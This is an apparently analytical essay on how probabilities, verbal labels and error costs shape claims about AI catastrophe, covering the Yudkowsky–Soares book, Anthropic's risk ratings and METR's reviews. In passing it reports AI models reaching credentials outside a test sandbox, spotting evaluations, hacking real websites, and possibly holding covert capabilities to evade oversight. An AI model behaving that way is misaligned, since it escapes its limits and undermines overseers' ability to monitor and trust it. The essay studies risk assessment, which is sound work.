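|---|---|
| 99% | 1/99 as bad as a false alarm |
| 95% | 1/19 as bad |
| 10% | 9 times as bad |
| 1% | 99 times as bad |
| 0.01% | 9,999 times as bad |

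Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99% could dismiss the danger only if they thought a needless halt to AI was more than 99 times as bad as a catastrophe. Hardly anyone thinks that, so views about how bad each error would be have almost no effect on the verdict. At 10%, people who disagree about how much harm or good a halt would do can easily reach opposite verdicts.

Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI is safe should still treat the danger as real if missing it would be 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and many people think extinction would be at least that bad. So even a very confident claim that AI will not cause catastrophe may depend on values in a way that an equally confident claim that it will does not.

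### The conditional in the book's title

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. They say they are not exaggerating. They also say the situation is not hopeless, because nobody has built such a machine yet and people can still prevent it. Since their claim is conditional, it could be true even if humanity bans superintelligence and flourishes.

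Two people can have the same p(doom) but disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence would have a 95% chance of killing everyone if built, but sees only a 20% chance that anyone will build it. Another is certain that someone will build it and thinks it would have a 19% chance of killing everyone. Both have a p(doom) of 19%. If a company asked them whether to start building it tomorrow, the first would say it would almost certainly kill everyone, while the second would expect humanity to survive.

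Soares has also made an unconditional comparison. According to RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), he thinks it's a good bet that a child born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. If 90% of the children AI doesn't kill finish high school, the comparison implies a chance of death from AI above 47%.

The conditional claim appears to express a very high probability. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares complains that people mishear him as saying the risk is tiny but deserves attention because so much is at stake. He says building superintelligence soon would be a death sentence, and he would be very surprised if it went well. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* puts Yudkowsky's p(doom) at roughly 95 to 100%, though the figure is second-hand.

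Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to be so confident to justify the policy they want, since by the standard on their book's website a 5% risk would be more than enough. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, separates three claims in the book: that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, that humanity may well build it that way, and that people should take dramatic action to stop until they have better methods. A reader could accept the third claim without being nearly certain of the first.

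Harms also denies that the book is meant to make readers more than 90% confident that its title is true. He thinks a non-expert who finishes this one short book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made a mistake, since their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and failing to find them. That view of evidence is sensible, but it leaves readers without a number for how far the book's arguments should move them. Someone whose estimate rises from 2% to 10% will have to consider error costs, even if Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to.

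Error costs may still have influenced the wording. Soares told Clearer Thinking that many people have dire concerns about AI but won't state them bluntly for fear of sounding crazy, and that the book was an attempt to state them bluntly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a grantmaker recalls asking MIRI what it had that other safety organizations lacked and being told "moral clarity". A person can believe a claim and also choose to state it bluntly because of the likely effect.

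### Asking for a policy instead of a number

Yudkowsky dislikes the question "what is your p(doom)?" *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he gives five objections:

- People should state the probability of doom given some course of action.
- People with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen.
- The numbers are rough, and forcing intuitions into this form may distort them.
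- Most people have had no training in giving calibrated probabilities.
- In practice the number works as a badge of identity, like an astrological sign.

The first two objections call for more detailed probabilities, which Jeffrey could accept. The third is a bigger problem for him, because if Yudkowsky has no settled number, "everyone dies" isn't shorthand for one and may be closer to an outright belief than to a credence of 0.97 or 0.99. For a decision about a halt, though, the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 hardly matters.

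Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One commenter replied that every policy leaves some probability of extinction, and asked whether Yudkowsky meant lowering it to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Another proposed keeping the risk from AI no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Deciding what counts as "preventing" extinction means choosing an acceptable level of risk, so people who agree on how much each policy would reduce the danger could still name different minimum policies if their values differ.

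### Belief and acceptance can come apart

Steel took the idea of accepting a claim as a premise from Cohen, who distinguished it from believing the claim, which means being disposed to feel that it is true. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent without believing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman drew a similar distinction and emphasized that what it is reasonable to accept can change with the context, while belief should change only with the evidence. For example, a couple who expect building work to cost £80,000 might plan on £100,000 when deciding whether they can afford it, but still say £80,000 when a friend asks what they think it will cost.

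One endorsement on the book's website illustrates this distinction. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center, is sceptical that the current path will lead to extinction. But he allows that this may be a failure of imagination, and thinks it is time for prudent steps against the worst outcomes. He accepts the danger for the purpose of making policy without believing that the catastrophe will happen. Conversely, a researcher who believes that AI will kill everyone within 20 years might not accept this for the purpose of financial planning, and still pay into a pension.

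If Shanahan told a journalist "we must assume that AI could kill us all", he would be accepting the claim in Bratman's sense, and the costs of error would be a good reason to do so. If Soares used the same words, he would be understating what he believes. Listeners can't tell whether a speaker is accepting the claim or understating a belief unless the speaker also reports a credence.

### Levi's reply to Rudner

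In his 1960 reply to Rudner, Isaac Levi agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, and so rejected Jeffrey's solution, but he denied that they need to weigh ethical consequences to do so. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi 1982) sets out Levi's reply. A person can accept a hypothesis with no practical objective in mind, so accepting it is not the same as choosing to act on it. Scientists do need some minimum probability for acceptance, but standards of scientific inference, rather than their own values, might determine that minimum.

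In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Levi proposed that scientists should want conclusions that are both true and informative. Suppose a question has *n* possible answers, all equally informative. A scientist can rule some out and leave the rest open. Leaving more answers open makes the conclusion more likely to be true but less informative. Give a true conclusion 1 point, and charge *q*/*n* for each answer left open, where *q*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the scientist values information compared with avoiding error. Leaving open an answer of probability *p* adds *p* to the expected score and costs *q*/*n*. So the scientist should rule it out when

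p < q/n.

The question "Will AI cause a catastrophe this century?" has two answers, yes and no. If *q* is 0.2, the scientist should rule out any answer with a probability below 10%, however bad a catastrophe would be. Ada and Ben, who both have a credence of 5%, should therefore accept that AI will not cause a catastrophe. Someone at 15% should suspend judgment, and someone at 95% should accept that AI will cause one.

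Audi distinguishes whether a hypothesis is scientifically acceptable from whether it is reasonable to act on it, given how probable it is. He imagines a scientist who accepts that a drug is not toxic but wants more tests before supporting its general use. "One may embrace before one is ready to trust," he writes. Similarly, it would not be absurd for Ada to accept "no catastrophe" as the best answer to a scientific question but still think a 5% risk intolerable and campaign for strict regulation.

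Unlike Cohen and Bratman, Audi thinks that scientific acceptance implies belief, usually along with a belief about how good the evidence is. He is also wary of rules for accepting whatever is probable enough. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, someone using a threshold of 99.9% would believe of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. Arguments about AI can go wrong in a similar way. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks that the book's argument depends on three open questions. A reader who was 90% sure of the answer the argument needs to each question, given the answers before it, could accept all three answers at a threshold of 90%. But the probability that all three are right is about 73%, so by the same rule the reader shouldn't accept the conclusion.

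Levi's rule avoids the lottery problem if the question is which ticket will win, because each ticket's probability of 1/1,000 is never below *q*/1,000. But under this rule, what a scientist should accept depends on how the question is framed. Suppose a researcher treats extinction, permanent loss of control and mass harm as mutually exclusive and gives each a probability of 4%. Catastrophe then has a probability of 12%, and on the yes-or-no question the researcher should suspend judgment. If the question instead lists the three catastrophes and "none of these" as four answers, the rule excludes any answer with a probability below 5%, and the researcher should accept that there will be no catastrophe.

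The value of *q* is also a choice, but Audi doesn't think this brings ethics back in. Scientists may draw the line in different places without making a moral judgment, just as people may disagree about whether something is blue. Henschen, defending Levi, gives the discovery of the Higgs boson as an example. Physicists required a result so strong that chance alone would produce one like it only about once in 3.5 million trials. They had scientific reasons for this, such as the many places in the data where a fluke could appear and the research that a false discovery would misdirect.

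Henschen also follows Levi in holding that a scientist whose evidence for a claim falls short should suspend judgment instead of accepting its opposite. This seems right for AI, since failing to prove either that superintelligence would kill everyone or that it would be safe does not establish the other. If scientists had to meet anything like the physicists' standard, few could make a flat claim either way.

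### LeCun's denials

In June 2023 LeCun told the BBC that some experts' fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He thought that computers would become more intelligent than people, but not for many years, and that anyone who realized a system was unsafe would not build it. He compared asking how to make smarter-than-human AI safe to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe.

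These remarks don't contradict the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. LeCun was predicting that people won't build a superintelligence that would kill them, whereas the book is about what would happen if they did. The two sides disagree over whether builders would discover a problem in time to fix it. LeCun expected engineers to improve AI the way they improved jet engines. Soares told Clearer Thinking that AI systems can already tell when someone is testing them, and that a real superintelligence wouldn't let people discover the problem until it was too late. Neither side needs to mention the costs of error to argue over this factual question.

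We can't tell from LeCun's words how small he thought the probability was. On Levi's account with *q* at 0.2, he could properly accept that AI will not destroy humanity at any credence in catastrophe below 10%. The difference between 5% and one in a million matters a great deal to a listener deciding what to do. LeCun also told the Financial Times in 2023 that regulating AI research would be counterproductive. That conclusion doesn't follow from the denial alone. It also requires either a very low credence in catastrophe or the judgment that regulation would do a lot of harm or little good.

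Levi's reply is weakest here, because it is about what a scientist accepts, and speaking to the BBC is an action with consequences. Henschen discusses a comparison by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in which seismologists are 95% sure that there will be no major earthquake in the next few days. They could tell residents it is safe to stay, or they could advise them to leave if being at home during an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving for nothing. Schurz recommends the conditional advice, which leaves the value judgment to the residents. He mentions the Italian experts who were convicted over reassurances given before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009. An appeal court later overturned all but one of the convictions.

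Audi considers a similar objection from the philosopher James Gaa, who thought it unethical for a scientist to ignore a policy maker's higher costs of error. Audi replies that scientists also have the responsibilities of any other person, and should give the policy maker more information if they can. But he hopes their figures will come from a search for truth, not from their moral judgments. By that standard, LeCun could keep his belief and his reasons for it, but he should give a government a more precise answer than "ridiculous".

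### Two signed statements

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, published a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026) reports that the signatories urged world leaders to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. They were calling for a policy and didn't have to agree on how large the risk was, although the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes the statement as a warning that AI poses a serious risk of extinction.

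Suppose a safety programme would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. In a world of eight billion people, it would save about eight million lives in expectation for someone who puts the risk at 1%, and about 760 million for someone who puts it at 95%. Either figure could justify ranking AI risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, whose public estimate was 10 to 20%, could therefore sign the same statement as Yudkowsky and Soares, who were far more pessimistic. The signatures show that many people thought the risk worth reducing, but very little about how likely they thought extinction was.

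The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes a stronger demand. Its signatories, who include Hinton and Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This works as an acceptance rule, under which development must wait until scientists accept the hypothesis that it is safe, and uncertainty counts in favour of waiting. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance could sign, and so could someone who thinks it has a 99% chance, though only the first would need to weigh the costs of error to reach that verdict.

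The rule depends heavily on what it takes for a scientist to accept that superintelligence is safe. If scientists follow Levi, with *q* at 0.2, they could all agree that it is safe while each gives catastrophe a 9% chance. Bengio, who considers even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable, almost certainly did not want that. Rudner would say that scientists must set a stricter standard because of what is at stake. But then each scientist has to decide how much risk is tolerable for everyone else, and those with different values could disagree about whether superintelligence is "safe" even if they give catastrophe the same probability.

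A better solution would be to include the value judgment in the definition of "safe". If the public or its representatives defined "safe" as a chance of catastrophe below, say, one in 10,000, scientists could ask whether the evidence supports a probability that low. They would still have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, but they would no longer be choosing the tolerable risk. That comes close to Jeffrey's division of labour, and it would give the requirement for public support a specific purpose, which is to set the tolerable risk.

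### Premises taken as settled

People can also accept claims about AI without stating them. Bareis and colleagues looked for unstated assumptions in academic writing on existential risk from AI. They searched two databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024, found 233 entries and narrowed them to 81 papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

They found that some authors assume AI will become conscious or self-aware but offer no evidence that it can. Many describe AI's abilities as growing steadily on their own, and almost none discuss what this growth depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. An exception is the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and falling research productivity make runaway growth in intelligence unlikely. Some conclusions are as flat as the book's title. In one of the papers, Dung argues that AI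 will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book appeared after the search. Soares says it is a common misunderstanding of his view that machines must be conscious to be dangerous. An author who doesn't mention chips also hasn't necessarily overlooked them. Someone who asks what would happen *if* a superintelligence existed can set aside how people would build it, just as a study of how to evacuate a city during a flood needn't predict the flood. In Bratman's terms, such authors accept a premise for one inquiry, and may still think it improbable.

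Conditional claims can mislead when readers forget the "if". Bareis and colleagues use the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" for arguments that begin with a mere possibility and end by treating it as something people must deal with now. A policy maker who reads many papers about controlling superintelligence may conclude that experts expect it soon, when the authors have only assumed it. People also drop the condition when they repeat the book's title as "everyone dies".

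Bareis and colleagues also distrust numerical forecasts, which they think give speculation an air of precision and authority. Flat claims avoid false precision, but they make a weak premise harder to notice. Carlsmith puts his first premise at 65%, and a critic can substitute a lower figure. A paper that simply assumes that premise gives critics no figure to dispute.

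## Company ratings of risk as low

AI companies that assess their own models usually publish a label such as "low" rather than a probability or an unqualified claim. The label is closer to a verdict if the people who chose it considered how bad it would be to choose wrongly, but readers may take it for a rough probability.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a series of ratings of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (roughly, when a model acts on goals or reasoning its developers would object to). *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the earliest rating in the table. The next two come from Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The fourth comes from the August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July. Help Net Security (2026) reported the last one in *Claude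 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

| Published | Models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
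| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

In April Anthropic kept its label but added that the risk had gone up, so its staff evidently saw differences too small for the labels to show. In November the label again stayed at "low". When Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A reader who sees only the two labels can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk rose or fell.

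### What "low" refers to

In the February edition, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilization of global systems, but it doesn't say what probability counts as low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium", and so expects any conclusion to be "kind of vibey".

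The August rating reflects the severity of harm as well as its probability. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned models with its safeguards in place, which is the product of how likely misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm would get past the safeguards. A 1% chance of ten million deaths and a 0.01% chance of a billion deaths both come to 100,000 expected deaths, so both should get the same label. Readers who want the probability on its own, as Jeffrey recommended, can't work it out from a rating of "low".

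Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose the industry creates a 2% chance of catastrophe, and would still create a 1.9% chance without Anthropic. Anthropic then adds 0.1 percentage points, which might seem low even to someone who finds 2% intolerable.

Anthropic reasons mostly in words, whereas Carlsmith multiplied numbers. In August it concluded that severe, unnoticed misalignment that widely affects a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four claims support this, two worded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". If those words mean 15% and 30%, each for someone who started at 50% and saw only one line of evidence, then four independent lines would together lower the probability to about 0.6%. If all four rest on the same evidence, the probability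 may be no lower than 15%. They do overlap, since several assume that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get round Anthropic's oversight unnoticed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models had these capabilities.

Anthropic thought its claims supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" in "an abundance of caution" because its uncertainty had increased. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz describes one failure that bears on how far to trust the company's monitoring. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

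Doubt about an argument can raise a credence without any appeal to ethics. Leaving aside the amount of harm, suppose Anthropic's claims support a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, and it is 95% sure of its reasoning but would put the chance at 3% if that reasoning were wrong. Its overall credence should then be about 0.2%. If "very low" ends at 0.1%, "low" is the accurate label. If the 3% were instead 0.5%, its overall credence should be about 0.07%. "Very low" would then be accurate, and choosing "low" would be a precaution of the kind Rudner described, taken because understating the risk is worse than overstating it. "Caution" suggests that error costs influenced the label, while "increased uncertainty" suggests a change of credence, and without numbers we can't tell how much each contributed.

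Mowshowitz also points out an inconsistency. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk could not have been "very low" anyway. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call it medium.

### Why METR could agree with the rating and reject the evidence

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published its review of the misalignment rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October 2026. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than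 because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These judgments are compatible because a catastrophe requires more than a misaligned model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and a model with such aims would have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe at its current ability. The overall risk is 0.1%. Someone can call that low and still object that 20% is far too high to rule out misalignment. If the next model is capable enough to raise the 0.5% to 25%, the overall risk becomes 5%, even though the chance of dangerous aims is still 20%. A rating of "low" that depends on limited capabilities can therefore go out of date quickly.

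Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one, which limits how much the rating should change anyone's estimate. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that the risk is higher than "low", and that an assessment of this kind yields "low" 95% of the time when that is correct and 70% of the time when it isn't. A "low" rating should then reduce the reader's 10% only to about 7.6%. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

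METR had reached a similar split verdict in May 2026 on a different danger. Anthropic's February edition rated as "very low" the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but not with the case for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticized the survey's small sample, its framing and the miscounting of one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

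A Jeffreyan can accept all of this. A credence should reflect everything a person knows, and METR knew more than Anthropic had written down. It could form a best guess about the risk without considering how bad a catastrophe would be. But whether evidence is adequate depends on its purpose, and people reasonably demand more evidence when a mistake would be worse. So the costs of error probably influenced METR's criticism that the evidence was inadequate more than they influenced its best guess.

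### Safeguards against a danger that nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic followed a rule that made the burden of proof explicit. It released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, without having decided that the model needed them. These safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. The safeguards, which Anthropic describes in its February edition, include filters that screen conversations as they happen, manual vetting of users who want an exemption, and controls to stop thieves from taking the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

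Such a rule can take effect at a low credence. If "ruled out" means a probability below 2%, a company whose credence is 3% has to apply the safeguards, although it is 97% confident that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic didn't say what probability it had in mind. The threshold formula gives the right figure as F/(F + M), where F is the loss from needless safeguards, such as engineering time and harmless biology questions that the filters block, and M is the loss from releasing a dangerous model without them. Someone who thinks M is 49 times F should draw the line at 2%, and someone who thinks it is 999 times F should draw it at 0.1%.

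The rule accounts for the costs of error once, in how much proof it demands, so nobody has to inflate the 3% to be safe. The main danger is that newspaper readers will take "we cannot rule it out" to mean "it probably can".

If Anthropic had applied the same rule to misalignment in 2026, it would have had to require stricter safeguards, because Jurkovic and colleagues found that its evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment. Anthropic instead asked whether the risk was low. The difference may be justified, because the safeguards against weapons were ready for use in 2025 and left most users unaffected, whereas the surest precaution against a misaligned model might be to stop using it. In that case, F would be far larger and the threshold higher.

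*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling catastrophic risks, abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In February, after rating the risks as low, Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial work. The same company therefore estimates the risk, chooses the label and weighs the benefits of going ahead.

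### Steele's argument about coarse scales

The philosopher Katie Steele argued in 2012 that scientists who give advice may have to make value judgments even if Jeffrey is right about belief. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, she considers advisers who must report on a scale coarser than their own credences. Because no category fits exactly and each would mislead the audience in a different direction, Steele argues that choosing one means judging which error would be worse.

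Suppose Ada and Ben, who both have a credence of 5%, must tell a minister whether the risk from AI is "low" or "moderate". Nobody has defined the terms, but they know the minister takes "low" to mean about 3% and "moderate" about 15%. "Low" would leave the minister two percentage points too relaxed, and "moderate" ten points too worried. They should therefore say "low" unless each point of understatement is more than five times as bad as a point of overstatement. Ada thinks it is 99 times as bad and says "moderate", while Ben thinks it is 4 times as bad and says "low". If their credence were nearer the border between the two terms, smaller differences in values would be enough to change the answer.

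| Credence | "Low" understates it by | "Moderate" overstates it by | Say "moderate" if understating is worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 point | 11 points | 11 |
| 5% | 2 points | 10 points | 5 |
| 7% | 4 points | 8 points | 2 |
| 9% | 6 points | 6 points | 1 |

An obvious reply is that advisers could always choose the nearest label. In the table, that means saying "low" for probabilities up to 9%, which is the right policy for someone who considers the two errors equally bad. Steele can therefore say that rounding involves a value judgment too. A Jeffreyan might answer that an adviser who follows a known rounding rule isn't weighing the errors, much like the student who applies the 5% significance level, and that a minister who knows the rule can allow for it. That answer works where such a convention exists, but Anthropic has no public convention for "low", so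 whoever chose the label had to decide where it ends.

### An estimate just below two

Anthropic's scaling policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if AI doing the research causes it, as a possible early warning of much faster acceleration. In August 2026, the company's estimate of this speed-up was close to that threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what the company wrote in public and in private. In public it described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

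METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 40% chance that it had crossed the threshold. "Not yet" would then be the more likely answer, but acting on it would make sense only if missing the warning were less than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems strangely low for an early warning, which is meant to give people time to react before the danger arrives. The two costs also fall on different people. A false alarm would mean that Anthropic had to hurry the measures it planned to complete by the time its models reached the threshold. Mowshowitz's list of these includes ambitious security projects and full logging of all critical AI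 development. The harm from a missed warning could fall on everyone. Nothing public shows that Anthropic weighed such costs, and it may just have reported the answer it thought more likely.

More evidence did not settle the matter. Brinsa reports that METR later measured Anthropic's progress with a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The answer also depends on whether to count the whole speedup or only the part caused by AI. METR thought that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026, so even if the overall pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8.

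### Publishing the number or defining the label

Jeffrey's solution would have worked well for the acceleration estimate. Anthropic had a number and could have reported it as "slightly under 2, and quite possibly over". A company that wants to keep its labels could define them, for instance by stating that "low" means a 0.1% to 1% chance of catastrophe a year. Readers with stricter or looser standards could then work out what to do. Official panels on climate change have long used such scales.

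Even with fixed definitions, a company whose evidence supports anything from 0.5% to 2% still has to choose between "low" and the next label up, unless it publishes the range. Companies can also revise their definitions, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it reworded its threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to parse but fine. He expects that any leading company whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

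Sometimes a company has no probability estimate to publish. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says that the probabilities of the ultimate dangers of automated research are difficult to assess and that it has "no consensus on a specific likelihood".

A company's experts may also disagree, and its rating can then depend on how their estimates are averaged. If half of them say 0.1% and the other half say 5%, the ordinary mean is about 2.6%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 0.7%. Only the second figure is "low" under the definition above.

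A numerical estimate is also of limited use to readers who can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration, and METR said that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence could add to the danger, and a company has to weigh that harm when deciding what to publish, even if values played no part in its estimate.

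### Tegmark's demand for a percentage

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to give up such labels. In May 2025 he told The Guardian that companies building superintelligence should calculate the probability of losing control of it, and that feeling good about their chances was not enough. His own estimate was about 90%. He hoped that if several companies did the calculation and agreed, the result would create the political will for global safety rules.

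Tegmark co-wrote the paper that named the probability of losing control of AI the Compton constant. He and his students modelled how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones in four games. For a fixed gap in ability, supervision succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game and 9.4% of the time in a wargame. The probability of losing control is therefore about 48% if the real situation resembles the debate and 91% if it resembles the wargame. Readers can see the assumptions behind these figures, unlike those behind Anthropic's "somewhat unlikely", but the estimate still depends on which game someone chooses.

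The historical precedent, Compton's three in a million, is also doubtful. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller supports Bethe's view that ignition of the atmosphere was not a matter of probabilities. They found that the air would lose more energy than fusion in it would release. They gave a margin of safety instead of a probability, but still recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

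Even if companies published the percentages Tegmark asks for, somebody would have to decide what level of risk is too high. A company that calculated a 0.1% chance of losing control would be well within Bengio's limit of 1% for extinction, but more than 300 times over the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

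## Official scientific assessments of AI risk

A company that rates its own models estimates the risk, decides how much risk is acceptable and has a financial interest in the answer. Governments can separate the first two jobs by asking independent scientists what the evidence shows and then deciding for themselves what to do, as Jeffrey wanted. Two international bodies now assess AI in roughly this way, and both leave policy recommendations to others. But Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian each needed a probability, and neither body has given governments a probability of a severe loss of control over AI.

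### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned a series of scientific reports on general-purpose AI. The second edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

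They define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They don't estimate its probability, either as a number or with a verbal term that has a defined numerical meaning. They write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to merit attention given their potential severity.

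Those two groups may not disagree about the probability. Someone who gives an outcome a 1% chance could sincerely call it both "implausible" and "likely enough to merit attention", because the first phrase describes how probable it is and the second compares that probability with a threshold. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to factual questions about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people, and where people will deploy them. The answers could serve as premises in a chain like Carlsmith's, but Bengio and colleagues put no numbers on them.

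They do use numbers elsewhere. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities, and they use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for AI progress up to 2030. They list the lack of numerical estimates for loss of control as a gap in the evidence.

They also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. These are the costs of a false alarm and a missed danger, F and M, and the writers leave it to governments to decide how large each is. Jeffrey would approve of that, but he would object to an item in their list of evidence gaps, the difficulty of assessing when models are likely enough to undermine control "to warrant mandatory mitigation". Researchers can investigate how likely a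 given model is to undermine control, but no experiment will settle how likely is enough, because that depends on F and M.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and will report every year, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel (2026) plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is one of the panel's two chairs.

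In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It is supposed to document consensus and disagreement among scientists. Members broadly agree with the findings but need not endorse every point. The panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions.

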